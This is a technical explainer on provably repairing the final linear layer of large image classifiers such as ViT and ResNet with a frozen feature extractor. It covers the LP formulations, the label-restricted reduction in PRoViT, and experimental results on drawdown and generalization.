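# Provable repair of the last layers of large vision models with a frozen feature extractor

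## Repairing a classifier while its feature extractor stays fixed

Provable repair changes a trained neural network so that it is guaranteed to meet a stated specification, such as labeling each of 500 listed photographs correctly. Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs, began working on provable repair around 2019. Large image classifiers have far more weights than a solver can adjust at once, so one approach is to change only the last layer or last few layers and keep the earlier layers fixed.

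### The backbone and the head

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The backbone, also called the feature extractor, turns an image x into a list of p numbers, the feature vector g(x). The head is one linear layer that turns the feature vector into a score for each class. This score is the class's logit:

z_c(x) = w_c · g(x) + b_c

Here w_c is the list of weights for class c and b_c is its bias. The weights W and biases b make up the head. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

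For example, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the sequence through a stack of encoder layers. These layers alternate self-attention, which mixes information between patches, with small feedforward networks. The output, g(x), is a vector of 768 numbers. The head maps it to 1,000 logits, one for each label in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so the head has 768,000 weights and 1,000 biases. Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (2024), used a version that labels 81.068% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Convolutional networks such as ResNet152 and VGG19 compute their features by sliding small filters over the image, but they also end in a linear layer.

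Nawas and colleagues motivate repair with a self-driving car whose network misreads street signs and traffic lights in bad weather. For example, the network might give a photograph of a street sign in fog a logit of 4.1 for "street sign" and 5.3 for "parking meter". The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, here −1.2, and the prediction is right exactly when the margin is positive. A repair that changes only the head must find new weights and biases that make this margin positive while the 768 numbers in g(x) stay the same.

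### Points and regions

A point specification, also called a repair set, is a finite list of images with their correct labels. One example is five hundred photographs of foggy street signs, each labeled "street sign".

A region specification constrains a network's output on every input in an infinite set. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier of handwritten digits whose accuracy drops from 96.5% to 20% when fog covers the images. The points on a straight line in pixel space from a clean image to its foggy copy show the same digit under different amounts of fog, and the specification requires the correct label at every point. The same construction works for the street sign.

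Most region specifications use polytopes, which are bounded convex sets with flat faces. A polytope can be described by its corners (the V-representation) or by a list of linear inequalities (the H-representation), and one description can be much larger than the other. The fog line has two corners. Another common region is the box of all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel value. With d pixel values, the box has 2^d corners but needs only 2d inequalities. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that nobody knows a general polynomial-time algorithm for converting either description into the other.

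The set of feature vectors that g produces from a region is the region's feature image. For the fog line, this is generally a curve in 768-dimensional space, so classifying both ends correctly does not guarantee correct classification between them. If the network is locally linear, meaning that it acts as a single affine function over the whole region, the line stays straight and checking its two ends is enough. Otherwise a method may use an enclosure, a simpler set that provably contains the feature image, such as a box with a lower and an upper bound on each of the 768 features.

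Repairing more individual points does not guarantee that the whole region is repaired either. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, tried this on a small aircraft collision-avoidance network. They repaired one faulty input, searched the region for another, added it to the list and repaired the network again. The search that followed the third repair had not finished after several days, and they stopped it.

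### What a method promises and what it only measures

A repair method is sound if every network it returns meets the specification. For example, if a sound method returns a new head for the 500 foggy signs, that head labels all 500 correctly. A method is complete if it finds a repair whenever one of the allowed kind exists. If a complete method that may change only the head finds no repair, then no head meets the specification, though changing the backbone might still work.

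Researchers do not always agree on which repair methods are sound and complete. *PRoViT*, by Nawas and colleagues, is sound but, as they state, not complete. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) claims both properties in its title for REASSURE, which attaches small patch networks to the original one. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), reject both claims, citing the analysis by Tao, Nawas and colleagues.

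Researchers use test sets to measure two further quantities, drawdown and generalization, on images outside the specification. Drawdown is the accuracy that the network loses on images representing its existing capabilities. If it labels 81% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly before the repair and 79% after, the drawdown is two percentage points. Generalization is the accuracy it gains on images that resemble the repair set without belonging to it. If its accuracy on foggy street signs outside the repair set rises from 20% to 60%, the generalization is 40 points. Soundness does not guarantee low drawdown or high generalization. *RepTran* (2026), which presents a search-based repair method for transformers, states that a network can get every image in the repair set right and still fail on similar ones.

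### Verification, fine-tuning and certified training

Verification leaves the network unchanged and either proves that a property holds or produces an input that violates it. For the fog line, a verifier would either prove that no amount of fog leads to a wrong label or return an amount that does. Such counterexamples are natural candidates for a repair set.

Fine-tuning continues training the network by gradient descent on a small set of new images, without guarantees about the result. It may stop with some signs still misclassified, and as Sotoudeh and Thakur observe, this failure does not show that no solution exists, since other training settings might have found one.

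For a finite repair set, Nawas and colleagues count fine-tuning as provable repair if it continues until the network classifies every image in the set correctly, since the stopping rule then guarantees the result. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on each image. A solver can also find the smallest possible change to the weights and, if the method is complete, establish when no repair exists. Repairs over a region can't be checked image by image, because a region contains infinitely many images.

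Certified training usually trains a model from scratch, with an objective that penalises the worst case in a small box around each training image. A verifier then checks, image by image, where the model is stable, and the images of interest may not be among those that pass. Tao and Thakur start one of their experiments from a network of 51.9 million parameters that earlier researchers had trained this way on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It labels 28.85% of the test images correctly, and 20.46% of the test images provably keep their correct label under any shift of up to 1/255 in each pixel value. Provable repair, like verification, starts from a finished model, but the user specifies which inputs the model must get right.

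### Why the backbone stays frozen

Some of the reasons for keeping the feature extractor fixed are practical. Retraining the whole network with the foggy signs added requires the original training data. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that this data may be private medical records or valuable property, that its owner may have lost it, or that privacy rules may have forced its deletion. Even with the data, retraining takes days or weeks for a modest network and can introduce new errors. Without it, changing the feature extractor means adjusting a great many weights using only a few hundred images, with little to preserve the network's other behaviour. When Nawas and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of two vision transformers on such images, the networks lost most of their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

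A backbone may also serve several clients or tasks. Goldberger and colleagues describe a market in which vendors release almost fully trained networks and clients adapt them. If one backbone feeds several heads, such as one for street signs and another for pedestrians, any change to the backbone alters every head's input, so every head needs retesting. Replacing only the street-sign head leaves the pedestrian head's output unchanged.

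The remaining reason is computational, and it shows in a toy network from Goldberger and colleagues with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The hidden units are ReLUs, which pass a positive number through and replace a negative one with zero. On the input (3, 4) the hidden units take the values 0 and 2. Let w1 to w4 stand for changes to the weights of the first layer. The first output then becomes

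ReLU(3·w1 + 4·w3 − 5) − ReLU(3·w2 + 4·w4 + 2)

which has kinks wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Now leave the first layer alone and change the last one instead. The hidden values stay at 0 and 2, and the same output becomes 2·w3 − 2, where w3 is now the change to the weight from the second hidden unit. That is a straight line.

Each unit in the repaired layer is either on or off for each image, so m units and N images allow up to 2^(m·N) combinations. The repair problem is linear within any one combination, but choosing the right combination is difficult. Sotoudeh and Thakur state that repairing even a single layer is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and few computer scientists expect to find one. Tao, Nawas and colleagues say the same of networks whose only non-linear parts are ReLUs.

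Both papers cite Goldberger and colleagues, who reduce the repair of one layer to verification, which is NP-complete. This reduction shows that repair is no harder than verification, but it doesn't show that repair is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) directly proves hardness for a related problem. It encodes set cover in the training points to show that choosing the weights of a single ReLU to minimise its error on given data is NP-hard. Exact repair is different. A single ReLU that feeds the head directly is easy to repair, since each requirement on its output reduces to linear conditions on its weights. Combinations of units begin to matter once several feed the same logit.

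Freezing the backbone makes the feature vectors constants, so every logit is linear in the head's weights W and biases b. Finding a new head then becomes a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear inequalities and can be solved in polynomial time. The backbone has to process each repair image only once. Vision transformers have fewer repair options than ReLU networks because, as Nawas and colleagues note, the earlier repair methods that preserve a network's architecture cannot handle the encoder layers.

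Changing only the head limits the possible repairs. For this reason, *WARP* (2026), which repairs text classifiers, leaves the head unchanged and modifies the layer just before it. With 768 features and two classes, a head has only 1,536 weights, while a square layer of the same width has 589,824. This limit is much less severe for a head with 1,000 classes, though the head can still use only the information in the backbone's output g(x).

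### Five methods

The methods in this field differ mainly in how they handle the many combinations of active and inactive units. Goldberger and colleagues (2020) used a verifier for inner layers and a linear-programming solver for the last layer, and their image experiments used a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 150 units. PRDNN (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) keeps two copies of the weights. The first stays fixed and determines which units are on, while the second computes the output, which is then linear in the weights of any single layer of that copy. This guarantees repairs at individual points for networks with any common activation function, and over polytopes for piecewise-linear networks, but the repaired network no longer has its original architecture.

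APRNN, from Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), repairs a network without changing its architecture. It adds constraints that hold the units in a chosen on-or-off state, so it can miss repairs that need a different state. The paper lists scaling to ImageNet networks such as VGG19 and ResNet152 and guarantees over any V-polytope as separate features of the tool.

PRoViT (2024) changes only the head and repairs ImageNet vision transformers on thousands of images at a time. Its guarantee covers only the listed images, not the regions around them. PREPARED (Tao and Thakur, 2024) gives guarantees over regions. It uses linear constraints on the new weights to bound the network's outputs over a whole polytope, and it can freeze all but the last few layers to keep the optimization problem small. Its image experiments covered boxes around 50 foggy images for each of two networks, the TinyImageNet network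 with 51.9 million parameters and a 17.2-million-parameter network for CIFAR10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

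## Repairing the last layer at a finite set of images

Take one photograph x from the repair set, with correct label l and feature vector v = g(x). The repaired head labels x correctly when the logit of class l exceeds every other logit, which gives one inequality for each other class i:

(w_l − w_i) · v + b_l − b_i > 0

The backbone is frozen, so v is constant and the inequality is linear in W and b. A head with n classes needs n − 1 inequalities per image. For an image of a foggy street sign and the 1,000 ImageNet labels, one of the 999 inequalities requires "street sign" to score higher than "parking meter", the network's current, wrong label. The other 998 already hold, but the program has to include them because changing W and b could break them.

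The standard LP minimizes the change to W and b subject to these inequalities for every image in the repair set. Nawas and colleagues take it from Goldberger and colleagues and from Tao and colleagues, whose methods both reduce to this LP when only the last layer may change. No activation function follows the head, so the LP describes the repair problem exactly, without the on-or-off constraints that Tao and colleagues need for inner layers.

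The LP is therefore sound and complete for repairs that change only the head. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove both properties for any single layer of their two-copy networks, and also prove that the returned change is the smallest possible. Their result carries over to the last layer of ordinary networks because the two copies agree on everything before the head, so the repaired copy can replace the original.

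This guarantee holds however large the backbone is, but only for the listed images.

### Measuring the size of the change

A toy head with two features and three classes shows how the objective works. The class weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the biases are zero. An image with features (2, 1) gets these logits:

- class 1: 1·2 + 0·1 = 2
- class 2: 0·2 + 1·1 = 1
- class 3: −1·2 − 1·1 = −3

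The head predicts class 1, but the true class is 2. Suppose the repair may edit only class 2, and the new margin must be at least 0.2. The logit of class 2 then has to rise from 1 to 2.2, an increase of 1.2. If d1 and d2 are the changes to the two weights and d3 is the change to the bias, the condition is

2·d1 + d2 + d3 ≥ 1.2

Many choices satisfy this, and the objective selects the one with the smallest L-infinity norm, which is the largest single change in absolute value. The norm is smallest when both weights and the bias increase by the same amount a. This raises the logit by 4a, so a = 0.3. The new weights are (0.3, 1.3) with bias 0.3, and the logit is 0.6 + 1.3 + 0.3 = 2.2.

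The L1 norm of a repair is the sum of the absolute changes. Increasing the first weight by 1 raises the logit by 2, while the same increase anywhere else raises it by 1, so the repair with the smallest L1 norm adds 0.6 to the first weight and leaves the rest alone. The new weights are (0.6, 1) and the logit is 1.2 + 1 = 2.2.

In large heads too, an L-infinity repair tends to change very many weights slightly, while an L1 repair changes few. There is always an optimal L1 repair with no more non-zero changes than there are inequalities that hold with equality. A small example from Sotoudeh and Thakur repairs two points by adjusting a hidden layer with four free parameters, and the smallest L1 repair changes two of those parameters.

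Absolute values aren't linear, but extra variables let a linear program minimise norms that contain them. For L-infinity, the program adds one variable t, requires −t ≤ d ≤ t for every change d, and minimises t. For L1, it adds one variable per weight and bias, bounds each change by its own variable in the same way, and minimises the sum of these variables. The Euclidean norm would give a quadratic program, the kind *WARP* solves.

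The smallest repair also depends on how the norm treats the biases. The 0.3 above comes from measuring weights and biases together. Nawas and colleagues instead add the norm of the weight change to the norm of the bias change. With L-infinity, raising both weights by a then adds a to the total norm and 3a to the logit, whereas raising the bias by a adds the same amount to the norm but only a to the logit. The smallest repair therefore adds 0.4 to both weights and leaves the bias at zero. With L1 the two conventions agree.

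A small change to the head is only a proxy for a small change in behaviour. Tao and colleagues therefore also penalise the change in the network's outputs on the repair inputs, which is again linear in the unknowns when only the head changes. The abstract of Nawas and colleagues' paper also mentions the original output, but the objective in their formulas includes only the weights and biases.

### Why the inequalities need a tolerance

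The correct class's logit must be strictly larger than every other logit, since a tie for the top leaves the prediction to a tie-breaking rule. Linear programs use "less than or equal to" because a minimization problem with strict inequalities may have no minimum. In the toy example without a required margin, the L-infinity repair must add more than 0.25 to each of the three numbers, because at exactly 0.25 classes 1 and 2 tie at a logit of 2. Any amount above 0.25 works, but so does some smaller amount still above 0.25, so no smallest repair exists.

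Replacing "> 0" with "≥ m" for some small positive m solves this. The margin m also allows for numerical error, because solvers accept tiny violations of their constraints and the network computes with limited precision. Running the repaired network once on each image then shows whether the repair holds in practice.

The choice of m doesn't affect whether a repair exists. Multiplying W and b by the same positive number multiplies every margin by that number without changing any prediction, so a head that classifies the images correctly, however narrowly, can be scaled to reach any margin. But m affects the size of the change, and it usually sets the final margin of the hardest images, since the program minimises the change and stops once the constraints are met. *WARP* requires a gap of at least 1.0 between the correct class and its closest rival, and in all four of its experiments the smallest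 gap after repair was 1.000.

### Editing only the labels in the repair set

The standard LP is easy to state but large. For the head of ViT-B/16 it has 769,000 variables, 769 for each class. A repair set of 700 images adds 699,300 inequalities. Each inequality, written in terms of the weights and biases, involves two classes and so has 1,538 coefficients, for a total of about 1.1 billion.

Nawas and colleagues cut this down in PRoViT by using the fact that a repair set usually covers only a few labels. Let K be the set of labels that occur in it. If the images show only street signs and traffic lights, K has two members. Their reduced LP treats the weights and biases of the classes in K as unknowns and leaves the other 998 classes alone. For an image x with label l, it imposes two kinds of condition:

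- the new logit of l exceeds the new logit of every other class in K;
- the new logit of l exceeds the highest logit that the original network gave x, over all classes.

These conditions suffice because, on any repair image x, the logit of l exceeds that of every other class i. If i is in K, this follows from the first condition. If i is outside K, its weights and bias haven't changed, so its logit on x is still at most the highest original logit, which the logit of l exceeds by the second condition.

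Each image now contributes as many inequalities as there are labels in K. The original logits are known numbers, so one comparison with the highest of them replaces hundreds of separate comparisons.

For ViT-B/16 with 700 images and 14 labels, the two programs compare as follows. Both counts exclude the extra variables that encode the objective.

| | Standard LP | Reduced LP |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 769,000 | 10,766 |
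| Inequalities | 699,300 | 9,800 |
| Non-zero coefficients | about 1.1 billion | about 14.5 million |

The second condition is stricter than necessary for the proof. The repaired logit of l only has to exceed the original logits of the classes outside K, since the first condition covers the other classes in K. The second condition also applies to images that the network already labels correctly. For these images, the highest original logit is that of l itself, so the repair has to raise it further.

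### Why the reduced program misses no repair

Nawas and colleagues say that editing only the classes in K is sufficient in practice. A simple argument shows that it is always sufficient, in the sense that the reduced LP has a solution exactly when the standard LP does.

A solution of the reduced LP gives a solution of the standard LP, because combining the reduced solution with the unchanged weights of the other classes produces a head that labels every repair image correctly.

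For the other direction, we take any head that solves the standard LP and keep only its weights and biases for the classes in K. These satisfy the first condition, because the classes in K are in the right order on every repair image. They may fail the second, because a solution to the standard LP can lower a rival class's logit instead of raising the correct one. To fix this, we add the same constant c to the bias of every class in K. This raises all their logits by c on every image, so the differences between them stay the same. Since the repair set is finite, some c is large enough to lift the correct logit above the highest original logit for every image in it.

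A second image with features (1, 0) and true class 1 illustrates this on the toy head. The head already classifies it correctly, so K consists of classes 1 and 2. If the standard LP may edit all classes, the smallest L-infinity repair adds 0.15 to each weight and the bias of class 2 and subtracts 0.15 from each weight and the bias of class 1. On the first image, the logits of classes 1 and 2 become 1.4 and 1.6, so class 2 wins by the required 0.2. But 1.6 is below the highest original logit, which was 2, and the reduced LP requires 2.2. Adding a further 0.6 to both biases raises the logits to 2.0 and 2.2. On the second image, this raises the logits of classes 1 and 2 from 0.7 and 0.3 to 1.3 and 0.9, and class 1 still wins.

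This shifted head shows that a solution exists, but it isn't the smallest one. The smallest solution to the reduced LP changes no number by more than 0.3, which is twice the 0.15 of the standard LP. Restricting the edits to K never makes a feasible repair infeasible, but it can require a larger change.

By this argument, a repair always exists when all repair images share one label. If the repair set contains only 500 foggy street signs, for example, the first condition is empty, and raising the bias of "street sign" far enough corrects them all. This would also make the model classify many other photographs as street signs. The objective limits the bias, but neither LP constrains the model's output on images outside the repair set. With two or more labels, whether a solution exists depends on whether linear functions can separate the feature vectors of the different labels.

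PRoViT is incomplete in the sense that it can fail where a change to the backbone would succeed. Its LP variant finds a new head whenever one exists, provided the solver has enough time and memory.

### Fine-tuning the head, alone or before the LP

PRoViT has two further variants. The first, FT, runs gradient descent on the weights and biases of the head, without a solver, until every repair image has the right label. Its running time has no bound, and it runs forever if no suitable head exists. FT also has no term that keeps the change small, and it may alter the parameters for all 1,000 classes.

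The second variant, FT+LP, runs one iteration of fine-tuning on the head and then checks the repair set. If the head classifies every image correctly, it stops. Otherwise it solves the reduced LP starting from the fine-tuned head, so the highest "original" logit in the second condition comes from the fine-tuned network. The same proof of correctness applies. Nawas and colleagues present FT+LP as a compromise because, on vision transformers, LP loses the least accuracy on ordinary photographs and FT usually gains the most on images similar to the repair set.

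*WARP* states that this combination doesn't carry over to text classifiers, because the solver step destroys the generalization gained from fine-tuning. The reduction also helps little there, because a sentiment classifier has two classes, and a repair set with examples of both leaves no class to exclude.

### How long the two programs take

Nawas and colleagues compared the standard and reduced LPs on ViT-B/16, using the commercial solver Gurobi on a machine with 384 GB of memory. The images came from ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions. For each randomly chosen label, they took five photographs and used the fog and brightness versions of each at five levels of severity, or 50 images per label. They enlarged the repair set by adding labels.

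| Images | Labels | Standard LP | Reduced LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1,580 s | 17 s |
| 300 | 6 | 5,315 s | 94 s |
| 700 | 14 | 28,115 s | 261 s |
| 800 | 16 | out of memory | 304 s |
| 2,000 | 40 | out of memory | 1,423 s |

At 700 images, the standard LP took almost eight hours and the reduced LP took under four and a half minutes, making it 107 times faster. Beyond 700 images, the standard LP did not fit in memory. Where both finished, accuracy on other images was almost the same, so the larger changes that the reduced LP may need did not noticeably reduce accuracy in this experiment.

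The reduced LP's advantage shrinks when the head has fewer classes to leave out. Nawas and colleagues also tested two vision transformers, ViT-L/32 and DeiT, with their heads cut down to the first 50 ImageNet classes. The standard LP could then handle 2,000 images with 20 labels, taking 3,360 seconds on ViT-L/32 and 1,941 on DeiT. The reduced LP took 468 and 506 seconds. Across these tests, they report speedups of 2 to 9 times.

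### Why the number of labels drives the cost

Since the reduced LP saves work by leaving labels out, its cost climbs as the repair set covers more of them. Nawas and colleagues tested this on ViT-L/32 and DeiT with up to 400 labels, 40% of ImageNet. They used fog at a single severity and only five images per label, because memory ran short, and they moved to a larger machine with 1.5 TB of memory. The times for ViT-L/32 were:

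| Labels | Images | LP | FT | FT+LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 3,287 s | 14 s | 1,373 s |
| 200 | 1,000 | 30,094 s | 28 s | 14,399 s |
| 300 | 1,500 | 68,888 s | 40 s | 39,554 s |
| 400 | 2,000 | 151,557 s | 53 s | 111,958 s |

The last LP run took about 42 hours. On DeiT the same repair took 85,273 seconds, or nearly 24 hours.

The number of images can't explain the long running time. In a separate experiment on the same ViT-L/32, with four labels and the smaller machine, the reduced LP repaired 2,000 images in 440 seconds. With the same number of images and 100 times as many labels, it took 344 times as long on a better machine. The images differed, since the four-label experiment used four kinds of weather corruption and rotated copies. Repairing 10,000 images with 20 labels took only 3,095 seconds on the smaller machine.

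The difference comes from the sizes of the programs. Each new label adds a weight vector and a bias, which together make 1,025 variables for ViT-L/32. It also adds one inequality for every image in the repair set, because each image's correct class must now score higher than one more class. Going from 4 to 400 labels with 2,000 images raises the variables from 4,100 to 410,000 and the inequalities from 8,000 to 800,000. An extra image whose label is already in K adds no variables and only one inequality for each label in K. The solver's work grows faster than either count because it repeatedly solves systems of equations built from all the variables and inequalities.

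Fine-tuning avoids this problem because one gradient step computes all 1,000 logits for each image, however many labels the repair set contains. FT finished the 400-label repair of ViT-L/32 in 53 seconds. But its time depends on how many steps the repair takes, which is hard to predict. With 500 images per label on DeiT, FT took 2,282 seconds for 2,000 images and 1,950 seconds for 4,000, while the LP took 386 and 820 seconds. In the 400-label repairs, FT also lost far more accuracy on ordinary photographs than the LP did.

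One iteration of fine-tuning before the LP shortened the large repairs from 151,557 to 111,958 seconds on ViT-L/32 and from 85,273 to 41,217 seconds on DeiT, probably because the solver starts from a head that already classifies more of the images correctly. The LP has the same number of variables and inequalities as before, so the compute it needs still rises steeply with the number of labels.

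## What a last-layer repair does to other images

The LP checks only the images in the repair set, but after the repair the network uses the new head on every image. Suppose the repair adds d to the weights of class k and e to its bias. On any image x, inside the repair set or outside it, the logit of class k then changes by

d · g(x) + e

The toy head with two features and three classes shows what can go wrong. Its smallest L-infinity repair gave class 2 the weights (0.3, 1.3) and the bias 0.3, which corrected an image with features (2, 1). Now take a bystander, an image outside the repair set, with features (1, 0.9) and true class 1:

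| Class | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3·1 + 1.3·0.9 + 0.3 = 1.77 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −1.9 |

The repair moves the bystander from its correct class to class 2. The smallest L1 repair, with weights (0.6, 1), does the same because it gives class 2 a score of 1.5. When the LP can edit all three classes, it splits the change between classes 1 and 2, and class 2 still wins by 0.77.

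An image farther from the boundary keeps its label. If its features are (3, 0.5), the repair raises the logit of class 2 from 0.5 to 1.85, still well below class 1's logit of 3.

### Why a small change is only a proxy

The LP minimizes the change to the head because a small change limits how far any logit can move. If no weight or bias of a class changes by more than t, its logit on an image with features v moves by at most

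t · (|v_1| + … + |v_p| + 1)

For the bystander this limit is 0.3 · (1 + 0.9 + 1) = 0.87, which is exactly how far the logit of class 2 moved. The limit grows with the number of features. If 768 features each have a size of about 1, changing every weight by 0.001 can move the logit by about 0.77.

This is only an upper limit, and a larger change can do less harm to a particular image. If class 2 instead gets the weights (1.2, 1) and the bias −1.2, its score is 2.4 + 1 − 1.2 = 2.2 on the repair image, as required, and 1.2 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.9 on the bystander, the same as before the repair. The largest change is now 1.2 instead of 0.3, yet the bystander keeps its label. For an image with features (5, 1) and true class 1, the larger change does more harm. The class 2 score is 3.1 under the small repair and 5.8 under the large one, and only the large repair causes a misclassification. Which repair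 does less damage depends on where the ordinary images lie in feature space, and the size of the change gives no information about that.

In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) study agents built on large language models that edit the weights of image classifiers. A typical edit picks a direction d in feature space, adds a multiple of d to the weights of one class and subtracts it from those of another. Images whose feature vectors are orthogonal to d keep all their logits. For other images, the logits of the two edited classes shift in proportion to their features' dot product with d. The same algebra applies to last-layer repair, so a repair is most dangerous for images that resemble the repair set in feature space but have other labels.

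The reduced LP could protect such images directly. For a bystander whose correct class i lies outside K, the set of labels in the repair set, requiring every class in K to score below the original logit of i would be enough. This adds one inequality per class in K and no variables. In the toy example, this protection raises the smallest possible L-infinity change from 0.3 to about 1.09. But the inequalities may leave the LP with no solution, because they block the trick of raising all the biases in K together. Nawas and colleagues do not include these inequalities in PRoViT and rely on the small change alone.

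Their comparison of the standard and reduced LPs on transformers with only 50 classes shows how this can fail. In nine of the ten runs, the two programs' drawdowns differed by at most 0.16 percentage points. In the tenth, on DeiT with 1,200 images and 12 labels, drawdown was 8.00 points with the standard LP and 0.92 with the reduced LP.

The objective would lead one to expect the opposite, because the change found by the standard LP is never larger than the one found by the reduced LP when both use the same norm and tolerance.

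The L-infinity norm may be the reason. It measures only the largest change, so all the weights can move by up to that amount without increasing the objective, and the standard LP can move the weights of all 50 classes instead of 12. However, Nawas and colleagues allow both norms in their formulation, and a numerical problem in the solver could also produce one bad run in ten.

### Repairing vision transformers on corrupted photographs

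The main test of PRoViT uses full ImageNet heads. Nawas and colleagues picked labels at random and made 500 repair images per label from five photographs. They applied four corruptions (fog, brightness, frost and snow) to each photograph at five levels of severity, then rotated each result by −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 degrees. The repair sets covered 4 to 20 labels and so contained 2,000 to 10,000 images. Before the repair, ViT-L/32 classified 16–21% of these images correctly, and DeiT classified 17–24% correctly.

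The drawdown set is the 50,000 clean photographs of the ImageNet validation set, on which ViT-L/32 has 76.972% accuracy before repair and DeiT has 81.742%. The generalization set is the other 45 photographs of each label in K with the same corruptions and rotations, or 4,500 images per label.

The table gives drawdown, then generalization, both in percentage points. The last column shows a baseline that fine-tunes every layer until the model gets the whole repair set right or reaches a limit of 20,000 seconds.

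| Network | Images (labels) | LP | FT | FT+LP | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 | 2,000 (4) | 0.01 / 43.82 | 0.22 / 53.40 | 0.08 / 49.07 | 76.80 / 24.70 |
| ViT-L/32 | 6,000 (12) | 0.01 / 35.25 | 1.05 / 42.14 | 0.39 / 41.65 | 76.66 / 8.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | 10,000 (20) | 0.02 / 31.69 | 3.24 / 36.20 | 0.74 / 37.76 | timed out |
| DeiT | 2,000 (4) | −0.01 / 44.76 | 0.28 / 54.33 | −0.01 / 50.01 | 81.51 / 36.18 |
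| DeiT | 6,000 (12) | 0.00 / 34.77 | 1.43 / 41.74 | 0.14 / 40.37 | timed out |
| DeiT | 10,000 (20) | 0.05 / 31.45 | 4.33 / 35.75 | 0.62 / 37.49 | timed out |

The LP never lowered accuracy on clean photographs by more than 0.05 points, a net loss of 25 photographs out of 50,000, and it raised accuracy by 31 to 45 points on corrupted photographs not used in the repair. A negative drawdown means that accuracy on clean photographs rose slightly. The networks are large, and the guarantees cover each listed image but no regions.

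Fine-tuning every layer was far worse, leaving both transformers with between 0.17% and 0.35% accuracy on clean photographs. A network that uses only four labels can score at most 0.4% on a balanced test with 1,000 classes, so the fine-tuned networks had probably stopped using most of their labels. They classified their repair sets perfectly but generalized less than the networks with a repaired head.

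For all three variants of PRoViT, the gain on unseen images shrinks as the repair set covers more labels. Adding labels adds images, but each label still has only five underlying photographs, and the head has to separate more classes.

### The same repair on convolutional networks

Nawas and colleagues then ran the same experiment on ResNet152 and VGG19, whose accuracy on clean photographs is 78.312% and 72.376%. The table cells again show drawdown and generalization.

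| Images (labels) | ResNet152, LP | ResNet152, FT | VGG19, LP | VGG19, FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (4) | 11.28 / 52.90 | 77.92 / 56.58 | 1.03 / 50.14 | 56.01 / 52.92 |
| 4,000 (8) | 13.46 / 34.53 | 77.83 / 28.59 | 1.15 / 28.80 | 58.59 / 29.97 |
| 6,000 (12) | 18.21 / 35.88 | 77.54 / 33.09 | 1.36 / 28.45 | 53.09 / 29.19 |
| 8,000 (16) | 21.28 / 31.19 | 77.34 / 27.11 | 1.82 / 24.67 | 40.86 / 24.36 |
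| 10,000 (20) | 20.54 / 29.10 | 77.27 / 23.85 | 1.86 / 22.22 | 38.47 / 21.35 |

FT+LP, which runs one iteration of fine-tuning before the LP, still lost about 77 points on ResNet152 and 41 to 48 on VGG19.

Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits vision transformers and works badly on other architectures, with "extremely high" drawdown on both convolutional networks. That describes fine-tuning on both networks and the LP on ResNet152, but it fits poorly with the LP on VGG19, where drawdown was between 1 and 2 points. At 10,000 images, this was less than the drawdown from fine-tuning the head of either transformer, though still dozens of times the LP's drawdown on the transformers. But under the LP, the two convolutional networks differ by more points than VGG19 and the transformers do, and a simple split between architectures doesn't explain that.

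### What the two measures leave out

Generalization is measured only on images whose true label is in K, so a head can score well by giving the labels in K to far too many images. If K contained only "street sign", a head that gave every image that label would get the whole generalization set right.

The ResNet152 results suggest that something like this happened. After fine-tuning on four labels, the network classified only 0.392% of clean photographs correctly, or about 196. The validation set has 50 photographs per class, so 200 for the four repaired classes. The simplest explanation is that the new head gave almost every photograph one of those four labels. This head also had the highest generalization of any run on ResNet152, at 56.58 points.

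The experiment with 50 classes supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning the head generalized better than the LP in all ten runs on the full transformers, but on the cut-down ones it had the lowest generalization of any method in eight of ten runs. Part of its advantage on the full networks may have come from pulling images away from the hundreds of classes outside K, most of which the cut-down networks no longer have. The comparison is not clean, because the 50-class experiment also differed in using repair images without rotations.

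Drawdown includes images of other classes, but only clean ones, and it is a net figure. ImageNet-C is made from the same validation photographs, so the drawdown set contains the clean originals of both the repair and generalization images. Raising the logits of K probably makes the network better at classifying these originals. If K has 20 labels, it covers 1,000 of the clean photographs, and ViT-L/32 would normally get about 230 of them wrong. Correcting all 230 would add 0.46 points to overall accuracy, which could hide a loss of the same size on the other 980 classes.

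*RepTran* measures the break rate, the share of originally correct test images that the repaired network gets wrong. Images that the repair newly corrects do not offset these errors in the break rate.

The generalization and drawdown sets both leave out corrupted images of classes outside K. In the repair for foggy street signs, the generalization set contains other foggy street signs and the drawdown set contains clear photographs of parking meters, but neither includes foggy parking meters, which the repaired model may now label as street signs. Such images are the most likely to resemble the repair set in feature space, and a car driving through fog would encounter them constantly. With 20 labels in K, ImageNet-C contains 980,000 of them across the four weather corruptions and five severities, not counting rotated versions. Nawas and colleagues could have measured the repair's effect on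 these images with data they already had.

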